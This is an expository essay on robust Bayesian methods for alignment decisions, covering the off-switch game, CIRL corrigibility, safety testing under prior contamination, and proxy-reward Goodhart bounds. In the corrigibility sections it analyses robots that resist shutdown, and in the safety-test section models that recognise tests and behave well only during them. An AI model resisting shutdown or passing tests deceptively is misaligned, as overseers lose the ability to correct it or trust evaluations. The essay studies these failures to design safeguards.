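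Smoothed analysis takes a worst case over a class of distributions. Each $x$ defines a distribution over nearby inputs, a small cloud around $x$, and the adversary picks the worst cloud. The Γ-minimax formula also takes the maximum of an average, but over priors on reward functions instead of clouds of inputs. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, each cloud becomes a single point and the result is the ordinary worst case. When $\sigma$ is very large, the adversary's choice hardly matters, and the result is essentially an average over random inputs. For values of $\sigma$ in between, an isolated bad input can't dominate the result because it is averaged with its neighbors.

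The choice of class still needs evidence. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) note that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the entries in most practical linear programs are nonzero, whereas the noise in smoothed analysis makes every entry nonzero. If the noise affects only the nonzero entries, Klee and Minty's example remains exponentially hard for one version of the simplex method. More noise also improves the theoretical guarantee, although software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible. Bach and colleagues instead chose their assumptions after studying textbooks, manuals and source code and interviewing software developers, then proved a polynomial bound for a simplex method with features that real software uses.

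The simplex method supports the Bayesian's point that an alarming worst case can be irrelevant in practice. But engineers learned this by solving real problems with the method for decades, and alignment has no comparable record.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a prior to give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth $u$ to a human, but it doesn't know $u$. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide. A rational human allows the action when $u$ is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. The robot, which wants what is best for the human, therefore gains

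$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0)$$

from letting the human decide. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision is valuable to the robot as information about $u$.

The size of the gain depends on the prior. Suppose the robot's prior for $u$ is a normal distribution with a mean of 1. The last column gives the human error rate at which asking stops being worthwhile, assuming the human errs equally often for every $u$.

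| Standard deviation of $u$ | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.42% |
| 0.2 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.00000001 | 1 in 94 million |

If the action's expected value of 1 corresponds to an hour of the human's time, asking is worth up to five minutes when the standard deviation is 1, but less than 40 microseconds when it is 0.2. At 0.2, almost any time or effort spent asking, or any realistic rate of human error, would make the robot act without permission.

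Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If $\pi(u)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, and the prior is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(u)] - |\mu|\Pr(\text{correction}).$$

A *correction* is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain about $u$ and the human is more likely to allow the action when $u$ is higher. The second is the loss that corrections would cause if they were unrelated to $u$. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

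If $u$ could be anything from −1 to 1, a robot that minimized its worst-case regret would instead ask the human whenever the human was right more than half of the time, however unlikely the action was to do harm. This protects people from an overconfident robot, but it also lets anyone who is right 51 per cent of the time switch the robot off.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian calculation. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't fix this by making it as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot is ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) raises the possibility of designing priors that favor deferring to people. Such a prior would make the robot somewhat safer but less useful, and it would no longer be an honest estimate of what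 people want.

The incentive depends on other assumptions too. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds in which the human rejects the robot's first proposal and tells it to shut down. The robot stays on because it might still find a better action in the other 99 rounds. Letting the human answer "wait" solves this, because telling the robot to shut down then implies that no other action is worth trying. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. Even a robot that shares the human's goals may then resist shutdown, because it can have private evidence that the human is making a mistake. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning at all, or might doubt that it would learn people's actual preferences.

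### Errors in the prior

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that the robot's reason to defer can vanish if its programmers make a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games in which a robot tries to maximize a reward function that only the human knows. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds. The human knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. This robot prefers the risky action in both cases, so learning from the human which case holds won't change its choice.

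The faulty robot therefore ignores an instruction to shut down and loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since no game is worth more than 2 points, the average is negative whatever the human does. If the programmers instead build in a shutdown command that the robot can't refuse, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But this fails again if the robot can avoid the situation where the command works.

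The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't cover this faulty robot, because the theorem requires the robot to have correct beliefs about the human's reward. The robot gives the true reward function a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability under Bayes' theorem.

A Bayesian can reply that the robot needs a wider prior, one that allows for programming errors. Suppose the faulty robot gives the true reward function a small probability $q$. Its model also includes the fact that people give a random instruction 1 per cent of the time, split evenly between "go ahead" and "shut down". When someone tells it to shut down, it should obey if $q$ is above about 0.6 per cent. Such a small probability is enough because the instruction is strong evidence and the possible loss is large.

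Carey answers that the prior would have to allow for every error that might matter. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so programmers would have to use approximations, which can also contain errors. The wider prior works in the example because we already know which sign is wrong.

Another Bayesian reply is to check the model against data. Smitha Milli and colleagues propose that a robot follow orders for a trial period and test how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, the robot obeys people from then on. This would catch many mistakes, but Carey describes one that it would miss. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and treats both as the same action. Whenever the human chooses the good one, the robot sees the action it predicted, so its model passes the test, and after the trial the robot performs the bad one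 every time.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* includes the response that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work. He would like that part to be a small shutdown module whose code programmers can verify. The robot should have no incentive to disable the module, even if its prior, its reward function or its list of available actions is wrong. Such a guarantee would have to hold for a broad range of priors.

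## Reporting a range over many priors

The thesis *Robust Bayesian Analysis with Epsilon-Contaminated Classes (Unimodal)* assumes that questioning people about their prior (*elicitation*) can realistically produce only a class of plausible priors. For the coding assistant, that class was every tidy-up share between 10 and 30 per cent.

Suppose the coding assistant reads a remark that points to tidy-up. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the user wants tidying is 31 per cent if the prior share is 10 per cent, and 63 per cent if it is 30 per cent. Asking is the best response across this range, because it has a lower average regret than patching or rewriting whenever the probability is between 30 and 70 per cent. After a fix-only remark, the probability is between 3 and 10 per cent, and patching is always best. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a single prior. If the class had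 included shares up to 40 per cent, rewriting would have been best for some priors after a tidy-up remark, and the designer would have had to report that the choice depends on the prior.

*Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) distinguishes two ways that statisticians interpret classes of priors. Robust Bayesians want every prior in the class to be one that a sensible person could hold. In the theory of upper and lower probabilities, only the limits that the class produces have to be sensible. The calculations are much the same, but a robust Bayesian who finds an absurd prior in the class has a reason to remove it.

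### What each class encodes

With only two reward functions, a class of priors is usually an interval for the share of probability given to one of them. If the base prior gives tidy-up 20 per cent and up to a tenth of that prior may be wrong, tidy-up's share lies between 18 and 28 per cent. The choice of class matters more when the unknown can take many values, such as the number of points $\theta$ that a user would give for tidier code.

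| Class | Priors it contains | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | Mixtures $(1-\varepsilon)\pi_0 + \varepsilon q$ of a base prior $\pi_0$ and a contaminant $q$ | A reasonable prior, and how much of it could be wrong |
| Quantile | All priors that give chosen intervals the stated probabilities | How likely $\theta$ is to fall in each interval |
| Moment | All priors with a stated mean, variance or other average | Some averages |
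| Density-ratio | All priors whose density, up to a constant factor, lies between two curves | How much likelier one value could be than another |
| Unimodal | All priors with a single peak | That values become less likely with distance from the peak |

*Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) considers three versions of the ε-contamination class. The contaminant can be any distribution, any symmetric distribution with a single peak, or any distribution that leaves the whole mixture with a single peak. The first version is the easiest to compute, but Ruggeri lists it among the useless classes in *Bayesian Robustness* and complains that mathematical convenience has shaped many classes more than ease of elicitation has.

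Quantile classes suit elicitation, because people can answer questions such as "how many users in four would give less than two points for this?" Moment classes can also use opinions about observable events, because the probability of such an event is an average over the prior. For example, an expert may have no view on $\theta$ but a firm view on how often users will complain. For a density-ratio class, the designer might say that no value of $\theta$ between 0 and 10 is more than three times as likely as any other. Pericchi warns that the two curves that define such a class can be very hard to assess in general.

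Quantile classes include some strange priors, such as those that put all of an interval's probability on a single point. Requiring each prior to have a single peak removes these. Ruggeri reproduces an example by Berger and Anthony O'Hagan in which the base prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The single observation, 1.5, is $\theta$ plus a standard normal error. The quantile class fixes only the prior probabilities of six intervals.

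| Interval for $\theta$ | Posterior probability, base prior | Range, quantile class | Range, quantile class with a single peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.21 to 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.45 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| Above 2 | 0.11 | 0 to 0.23 | 0 to 0.16 |

For the interval from 0 to 1, requiring the prior to have a single peak cuts the width of the range by two thirds without adding a number to the prior. A designer who leaves the class of priors too wide may learn nothing. Pericchi notes that the class of all priors usually gives posterior probabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, and some much smaller classes do almost as badly, a problem called Bayesian brittleness.

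### The lowest posterior probability under contamination

Suppose a designer wants to know how probable it is that $\theta$ lies in a set $C$, for example the set of harmless systems. Write $f(\theta)$ for the probability of the observed data if $\theta$ is the true value. Under the base prior, the data have an overall probability of $m_0$ (the *marginal likelihood*), and $C$ has a posterior probability of $P_0(C)$. For the contaminated prior $(1-\varepsilon)\pi_0 + \varepsilon q$, Bayes' theorem gives

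$$P(C) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0P_0(C) + \varepsilon\int_C f\,dq}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0 + \varepsilon\int_C f\,dq + \varepsilon\int_{\text{outside }C} f\,dq}.$$

To make this as small as possible, the contaminant should put nothing inside $C$, because the same amount added to the top and bottom of a fraction below one raises it. Outside $C$, it should put all its weight where the data are most probable, since that makes the denominator largest. The lower limit is therefore

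$$\underline{P}(C) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0P_0(C)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0 + \varepsilon\,\sup_{\text{outside }C} f}.$$

Peter Huber was the first to study this range for arbitrary contaminants, in 1973, according to Sivaganesan's *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (1993). *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions* (Moreno, Martinez and Cano, 1996) extends the result to contaminants that must match stated quantiles.

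Consider a safety test that harmless systems always pass and harmful ones pass half the time. The base prior gives a new system a 0.9 probability of being harmless. After five passes, $m_0 = 0.9 + 0.1/32 = 0.903$ and the posterior probability of harmlessness is 0.997.

Now let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1 and allow any contaminant, including a kind of harmful system that passes every test. For such a system $f = 1$, so the lower limit is

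$$\frac{0.9\times 0.9}{0.9\times 0.903 + 0.1\times 1} = 0.887.$$

If the designer can rule out such systems, so that every harmful system fails half the time, the largest $f$ outside $C$ is $1/32$ and the lower limit rises to 0.993.

| Tests passed | Base prior | Lower limit if contaminants can pass every test | Lower limit if contaminants fail half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
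| 5 | 0.997 | 0.887 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.890 | 0.9998 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.890 | 1 |

More passes of the same test can't raise the middle limit above about 0.89. The worst prior in the class puts a weight of 0.81 on harmless systems and 0.1 on harmful systems that always pass. Both kinds always pass this test, so further passes don't change the ratio of their weights, and the probability that the system is harmless can't rise above $0.81/0.91$, or about 0.89.

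Ruggeri's objection to arbitrary contaminants is weaker here than in most statistical problems, because the worst contaminant in the safety test is plausible. A harmful model might recognize tests and behave well during them. A robust Bayesian who requires every prior in the class to be sensible would have to explain why it isn't sensible to assign a 10 per cent chance to such a model.

Partial knowledge of how often contaminants pass the tests helps a good deal. Suppose the designer wants a lower limit of 0.99. If contaminants pass each test with a probability of at most 0.9, 24 passes are enough. If that bound is 0.99 instead, it takes 250. If contaminants might pass every test, the designer can reach the limit only by using another kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the model's internal workings, to bring $\varepsilon$ below 0.9 per cent.

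Ruggeri describes a way to act on such a range in a study of a city's gas pipes. Engineers would replace a class of pipe if the probability of an excessive failure rate was above their threshold for every prior, leave it if the probability was at or below the threshold for every prior, and otherwise investigate further. In the safety test, the posterior probability after five passes ranges from 0.887 to 0.997, so a company that requires 0.99 before release would have to investigate further. If the company can't wait, it needs another rule, such as Γ-minimax.

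### Global and local sensitivity

Computing the range over a whole class is called *global* sensitivity analysis. In *local* sensitivity analysis, a statistician starts from the base prior and calculates how fast the answer changes when the prior changes slightly. For the lower limit above, the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ is

$$-\frac{P_0(C)\,\sup_{\text{outside }C} f}{m_0},$$

which is −1.10 after five passes when contaminants can pass every test. Extending this slope to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ predicts a lower limit of 0.886, very close to the exact 0.887. If contaminants must fail half the time, the slope is only −0.03.

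Derivatives are often easier to compute than ranges, but they describe only the effect of small changes to the prior. Moreno and colleagues consider a derivative's value hard to interpret on its own, and acknowledge that derivatives behave poorly with large samples. They instead use derivatives to compare different parts of a prior and decide where further questions would help most.

In Ruggeri's example about accidents at a company, the class of priors for the accident rate per worker fixed only the quartiles, at 0.38, 0.58 and 0.98. With the data for 1988, the estimated rate ranged from 0.05 to 0.58, which is too wide to be of much use. A derivative showed that the interval below 0.38 contributed most to this range. Splitting that interval in two and assigning a probability to each part narrowed the range to between 0.15 and 0.24.

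Asking an expert about the wrong part of the prior may not narrow the range at all. In an example by Moreno and colleagues, the base prior is again normal with mean 0 and variance 2, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and every prior in the class gives a probability of 0.5 to the interval between about −0.95 and 0.95 and 0.25 to the region on either side. After an observation of 1, the probability that $\theta$ is negative has a range 0.14 wide. Dividing the regions beyond ±0.95 into smaller ones and asking the expert for the probability of each doesn't narrow this range. Also fixing the probability of the interval between −0.95 and 0 narrows it to 0.08.

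### When only the tails differ

People usually know less about the tails of a distribution than about its center, so Moreno and colleagues suggest letting $\varepsilon$ vary, for example from 0.1 in the center to 0.4 in the tails. In their example, uncertainty about the tails does little harm because the observation lies near the center of the prior. It does more harm when the observation is far from the center.

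Sivaganesan shows this with the same base prior and observations with a standard normal error. The contaminated priors must keep a single peak at 0, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. He takes the interval that has a posterior probability of 95 per cent under the base prior, and computes the range of that probability over the class. For an observation of 1, the range is 0.945 to 0.951. For an observation of 3, it is 0.861 to 0.963, about 17 times as wide.

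Ruggeri reproduces an example from Berger's 1985 textbook that compares two priors for $\theta$. An expert says that the distribution of $\theta$ is symmetric with a single peak, a median of 0, and quartiles at −1 and 1. A normal distribution with variance 2.19 and the standard Cauchy distribution both fit this description. They differ mainly in their tails, which are much heavier for the Cauchy. The observation $x$ is $\theta$ plus a standard normal error.

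| Observation | Posterior mean, normal prior | Posterior mean, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| 4.5 | 3.09 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 6.87 | 9.80 |

Under the normal prior, the posterior mean is always $2.19/3.19$, or 69 per cent, of the observation, so the gap between them grows with the observation and reaches 3.13 at an observation of 10. Under the Cauchy prior, the gap is roughly $2x/(1+x^2)$ for a large observation $x$, which shrinks toward zero. The estimates differ because a true value above 10 has a chance of about one in 140 billion under the normal prior and one in 32 under the Cauchy, so the normal prior attributes much more of a very high observation to error. Nothing the expert said favors one prior over the other.

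Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009), in *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, recommend Cauchy and similar priors because the influence of these priors fades when they conflict with the data. In one example, experience with similar drugs suggests that about 20 per cent of patients will respond, but 16 of the 20 patients in a new trial do. With a conventional beta prior, the most likely response rate (on the log-odds scale) is 54 per cent. A Cauchy prior with the same location and scale on the log-odds gives about 77 per cent, much closer to the trial's 80 per cent. A reviewer objected that someone who had carefully built a prior would want it to count. Fúquene and colleagues replied that hardly anyone can tell whether their beliefs have normal tails or slightly heavier ones.

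Optimizing a proxy reward produces observations this extreme. Let $\theta$ be the true reward of an output and $x$ its proxy reward. For ordinary outputs, with $x$ between 0 and 2, the two priors give estimates of $\theta$ that differ by less than 0.2. But an optimizer looks for the highest proxy reward it can find. If true rewards follow the normal distribution above, the best of 10 candidates has an average proxy reward of about 2.8, the best of 1,000 about 5.8 and the best of a million about 8.7. As the search covers more candidates, the estimate depends more on the prior's tail, about which the designer knows very little.

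A heavy-tailed prior isn't necessarily the cautious choice when the data are proxy rewards. In a drug trial, there are good reasons to let patients' results override a mistaken prior. But an extremely high proxy reward may be wrong, and a Cauchy prior with normally distributed errors would lead the designer to accept it with almost no correction.

The tail of the error distribution can matter as much as the tail of the prior. Ruggeri reports calculations by Nariankadu Shyamalkumar that use a standard normal base prior with 10 per cent contamination, where the contamination is symmetric around zero and has a single peak. For an observation of 6, the posterior mean is between 2.87 and 5.87 if the error is normal. If the error is Cauchy with the same quartiles, the posterior mean is between 0.33 and 2.88, because the observation is then probably the result of a large error. The two ranges barely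 overlap, so a designer who varied only the prior and assumed normal errors would report a misleading range.

### Heavy-tailed errors in a proxy reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the proxy reward to keep the new policy $\pi$ close to the original policy $\pi_0$. The penalty is proportional to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

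$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $y$ is a response. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty also limits the damage from errors in the proxy. They wrote the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error, and found that the answer depends on the tail of $X$.

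They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy. This policy behaves exactly like the original most of the time, but on rare occasions it picks a response with an enormous error.

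For example, suppose that under the original policy the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t$ above 1. A new policy raises that probability to $10/t$, which increases the average error by about 15. If $t$ is 1,000, one response in 100 has an error above 1,000, and the policy's KL divergence is 0.15 nats. If $t$ is a million, one response in 100,000 has an error above a million, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. These errors are a thousand times as large and a thousand times as rare, so the average error still increases by about 15, but the KL penalty almost disappears. With normal errors of the same variance, increasing the average error by 15 would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

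If the true reward $V$ is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the original must have nearly the same average true reward. The proxy reward can still rise sharply, and Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. But they also proved that if $V$ and the proxy's error $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the best policy's average true reward grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty.

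The catastrophic result proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both grow during training, which could allow the true reward to rise too. They also pointed out that a bounded reward function prevents the problem. The favorable result requires independence, which probably fails in practice.

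They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of text looked approximately normal. So did the larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses, though its scores for random strings were harder to classify. A search for strings with very high scores found none that would make the strategy worthwhile. Giving the highest-scoring string in 1 per cent of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but samples of this size are weak evidence about much rarer responses, and a light-tailed reward is only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error.

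Later researchers changed the penalty. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, now points to a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues that uses the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of $(\pi/\pi_0 - 1)^2$ under the original policy. If this divergence is limited and the proxy is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, the gap between them is limited too. The reason is easiest to see for the error alone. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

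$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X] \le \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error under the original policy. In the example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.75, so no policy can raise the average error by 15 unless its chi-squared divergence is at least 300. The policy with $t$ at 1,000 has a divergence of about 100,000, and the one with $t$ at a million has about 100 million. Making the errors rarer and larger now increases the penalty. But the designer has to know that $\sigma$ is finite, which is itself an assumption about the tail.

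In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the *Rényi divergences*, a family with an adjustable order $\alpha$. The KL divergence is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and at $\alpha = 2$ the Rényi divergence is $\log(1+\chi^2)$. They assume that the chance of a reward more than $t$ away from its average falls at least as fast as $2e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$, where $K$ sets the scale and a smaller $\theta$ means a heavier tail. Under this assumption, any fixed limit on a Rényi divergence with $\alpha$ above 1 puts an upper bound on the average proxy reward, even when $\theta$ is below 1 and the tail counts as heavy. The theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as $1/t^3$. It also limits only the proxy reward, so any remaining increase could still be entirely error.

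Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. If the Rényi divergence of order 2 is limited instead, the weight grows only in proportion to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, and responses below the threshold get no weight. Zhang and colleagues also show that choosing the best of $n$ responses is fairly safe under their assumption, because the bound on the average reward grows only as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$.

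Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model and scored the results with a stronger one. Because ordinary reward models appear light-tailed on typical prompts, they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. With the KL penalty, the stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores rose and leveled off. But they used the same coefficient for every penalty, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than from the choice of divergence.

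## Choosing an action when the prior is a set

When some priors in a class favor one action and others favor another, reporting the range doesn't settle what to do. A coding assistant that has received a request still has to act or hold back. Γ-minimax rules rank each option by its average result under the worst prior in the class. There are several versions of these rules, and they can lead to different actions from the same class and data.

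### One decision under every criterion

Suppose a coding assistant has found the change with the highest proxy reward, and can either make it or leave the code alone. The change is worth 1 point to the user if the proxy is right and −10 if it is wrong, while leaving the code alone is worth 0. The designer thinks, based on earlier requests, that the proxy is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

If the proxy is wrong with probability $w$, acting is worth $(1-w)-10w = 1-11w$ on average. At 5 per cent this is 0.45, so a designer who trusts the estimate lets the assistant act. Acting stops being worthwhile when $w$ reaches 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. Under the minimax rule, the assistant does not act, however reliable the proxy has been, because the worst outcome of acting is −10 and not acting guarantees 0.

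Suppose the designer doubts a share ε of the prior and allows any distribution in its place. The probability $w$ can then be anywhere from $0.05(1-\varepsilon)$ to $0.05+0.95\varepsilon$. Under the Γ-minimax rule, the designer evaluates acting at the top of this range, where it is worth $0.45-10.45\varepsilon$, which is positive only if ε is below about 0.043. The decision can therefore depend on whether the designer doubts 4 or 5 per cent of the prior, a distinction few people could make with confidence.

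*Γ-minimax regret* uses the same formula with regret as the loss. With several priors, Lim and Park note, this can change the choice, because the best attainable reward varies from prior to prior. In the example, holding back has a regret of 1 when the proxy is right, and acting has a regret of 10 when it is wrong. If the assistant acts with probability $a$, its average regret is

$$(1-w)(1-a) + 10wa.$$

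When $a$ is 1/11, the regret is 10/11, or about 0.91, for every $w$. If ε is 0.1, $w$ lies between 4.5 and 14.5 per cent. Raising $a$ above 1/11 then increases the regret when $w$ is 14.5 per cent, and lowering it increases the regret when $w$ is 4.5 per cent, so 1/11 minimizes the worst-case regret. If ε is 0.02, $w$ is at most 6.9 per cent, so acting is better under every prior in the class and the rule selects it.

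| Criterion | Probability that the proxy is wrong | Choice | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior | 5% | Act | Average reward 0.45 |
| Minimax, reward | 0 to 100% | Hold back | Reward 0 |
| Minimax, regret | 0 to 100% | Act with probability 1/11 | Average regret 0.91 |
| Γ-minimax, reward, ε = 0.1 | 4.5 to 14.5% | Hold back | Reward 0 |
| Γ-minimax, regret, ε = 0.1 | 4.5 to 14.5% | Act with probability 1/11 | Average regret at most 0.91 |
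| Γ-minimax, reward, ε = 0.02 | 4.9 to 6.9% | Act | Average reward at least 0.24 |
| Γ-minimax, regret, ε = 0.02 | 4.9 to 6.9% | Act | Average regret at most 0.69 |

A designer who doubts a tenth of the prior thus makes the same choices as one with no prior. The prior affects the decision only if the designer trusts nearly all of it.

Over many requests, acting at random means making the change about one time in 11. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, explain the benefit of randomizing by imagining a game against an adversarial Nature. Randomizing helps only if Nature must choose before seeing which action is drawn. Otherwise, the designer can do just as well by picking a single action. In the example with ε at 0.1, that action is to hold back, because its worst average regret is 0.955, compared with 1.45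 for acting.

### When the rule is a Bayes rule

The game is also the usual way to find a Γ-minimax rule. The designer picks a rule $\delta$, Nature picks a prior $\pi$ from the class, and Nature wins whatever the designer loses. Write $r(\pi,\delta)$ for the Bayes risk. A *saddle point* is a pair $(\pi^*,\delta^*)$ from which neither player gains by moving alone:

$$r(\pi,\delta^*) \le r(\pi^*,\delta^*) \le r(\pi^*,\delta)\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Gamma\text{ and every }\delta.$$

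The right inequality means that $\delta^*$ is a Bayes rule for $\pi^*$, and the left one means that $\pi^*$ is the worst prior for $\delta^*$. If both hold, $\delta^*$ is Γ-minimax and $\pi^*$ is the least favorable prior in the class.

In the regret version with ε at 0.1, the least favorable prior gives the proxy a 1/11 probability of being wrong. Acting and holding back then have the same average regret, so every mixture of the two is a Bayes rule for this prior, including always acting. But always acting does badly if the proxy's probability of being wrong is really 14.5 per cent. Only by acting with probability 1/11 can the designer ensure that no other prior in the set gives a higher average regret. A least favorable prior can therefore narrow the choice of rules without determining which one to use.

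If the assistant can't randomize, there is no saddle point. Holding back is then the Γ-minimax regret rule, and its worst prior is 4.5 per cent, but the Bayes rule for that prior is to act. A saddle point is guaranteed to exist if there are finitely many reward functions, observations and actions, the designer may randomize, and the class of priors is closed and contains all mixtures of its members. When the unknown quantity is unbounded, such as an average that could be any number, there may be no least favorable prior.

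Larger problems have to be solved by computer. Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, give an algorithm for moment classes, which are sets of priors that fix or limit certain averages. The algorithm replaces the space of possible truths with a finite grid, so Nature only has to divide its probability among the grid points. It solves the game on that grid, adds points and repeats. Under continuity and other technical conditions, the solutions approach a Γ-minimax rule. Qiu and Luedtke tried the method on problems such as predicting how many new species a further survey would find.

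### Plans that change when the data arrive

The rules so far are *ex ante*: the designer chooses a complete plan before seeing any data. *Conditional* Γ-minimax waits for the data $x$, updates every prior in the class by Bayes' theorem, and picks the action with the smallest worst-case average loss under the resulting set of posteriors $\Gamma_x$:

$$\min_a \max_{\pi\in\Gamma_x} \sum_r \pi(r)\,L(r,a).$$

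The two approaches give the same actions when there is a single prior, but may give different ones when there are several. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the assistant asks a second model to review its change before deciding. The reviewer approves 60 per cent of the changes the proxy is right about and 40 per cent of the others.

| Γ-minimax regret rule | Chance of acting after approval | Chance of acting after rejection | Largest average regret |
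|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 22% | 0 | 0.870 |
| Conditional | 9% | 9% | 0.909 |

The probability that the proxy is wrong lies between 3.0 and 10.2 per cent after an approval, and between 6.6 and 20.3 per cent after a rejection. Both ranges include 9.1 per cent, so the conditional rule is to act one time in 11 whatever the review's result. The ex ante plan does depend on the result and has a lower worst-case regret. But a designer following the plan may be tempted to abandon it after a rejection. The plan is then to hold back, which has a worst-case regret of 0.934 under the updated priors, while acting one time in 11 would reduce this to 0.909.

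The two rules disagree because the rule applied before the review uses one worst-case prior for both outcomes, while the conditional rule can use a different one for each. After an approval, the worst prior for a designer who acts too often is 14.5 per cent. After a rejection, the worst prior for one who acts too seldom is 4.5 per cent. In the reward version of this example, the two rules agree because 14.5 per cent is always the worst prior for acting. Under both, the designer holds back whatever the reviewer decides.

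Lim examines what the conditional rule implicitly assumes. In one example, a government is considering a policy that researchers have studied in another population. The policy's effect there was either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect at home differs from this by at most 1. The government also believes that the average effect at home is zero, so the average harm if the policy is harmful equals the average benefit if it is helpful. This amount, $t$, is between 1 and 3. A study gives the correct sign of the effect with probability $p$.

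Before the study, a commitment to approve the policy whatever the study finds has an expected value of zero under every prior. If $p$ is 0.8, the expected effect after a bad result is $-0.6t$, which is −1.8 in the worst case, when $t$ is 3. After a good result it is $0.6t$, which is 0.6 in the worst case, when $t$ is 1. The two results are equally likely, so the commitment's average value under the conditional criterion is −0.6. A more accurate study would lower this value further, even though the government has committed to ignoring the results.

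The criterion assumes that effects are large after bad news and small after good news. Combining these assumptions into a single prior gives an average effect of −0.6, although the government had ruled out any average but zero. Lim considers some of the conditional rule's extra caution legitimate. Some values of the unknown predict the same data, so we can't tell them apart however much data we collect, and letting Nature redistribute probability among them after the data arrive doesn't contradict the evidence. But the rule shouldn't use priors that the decision maker has excluded.

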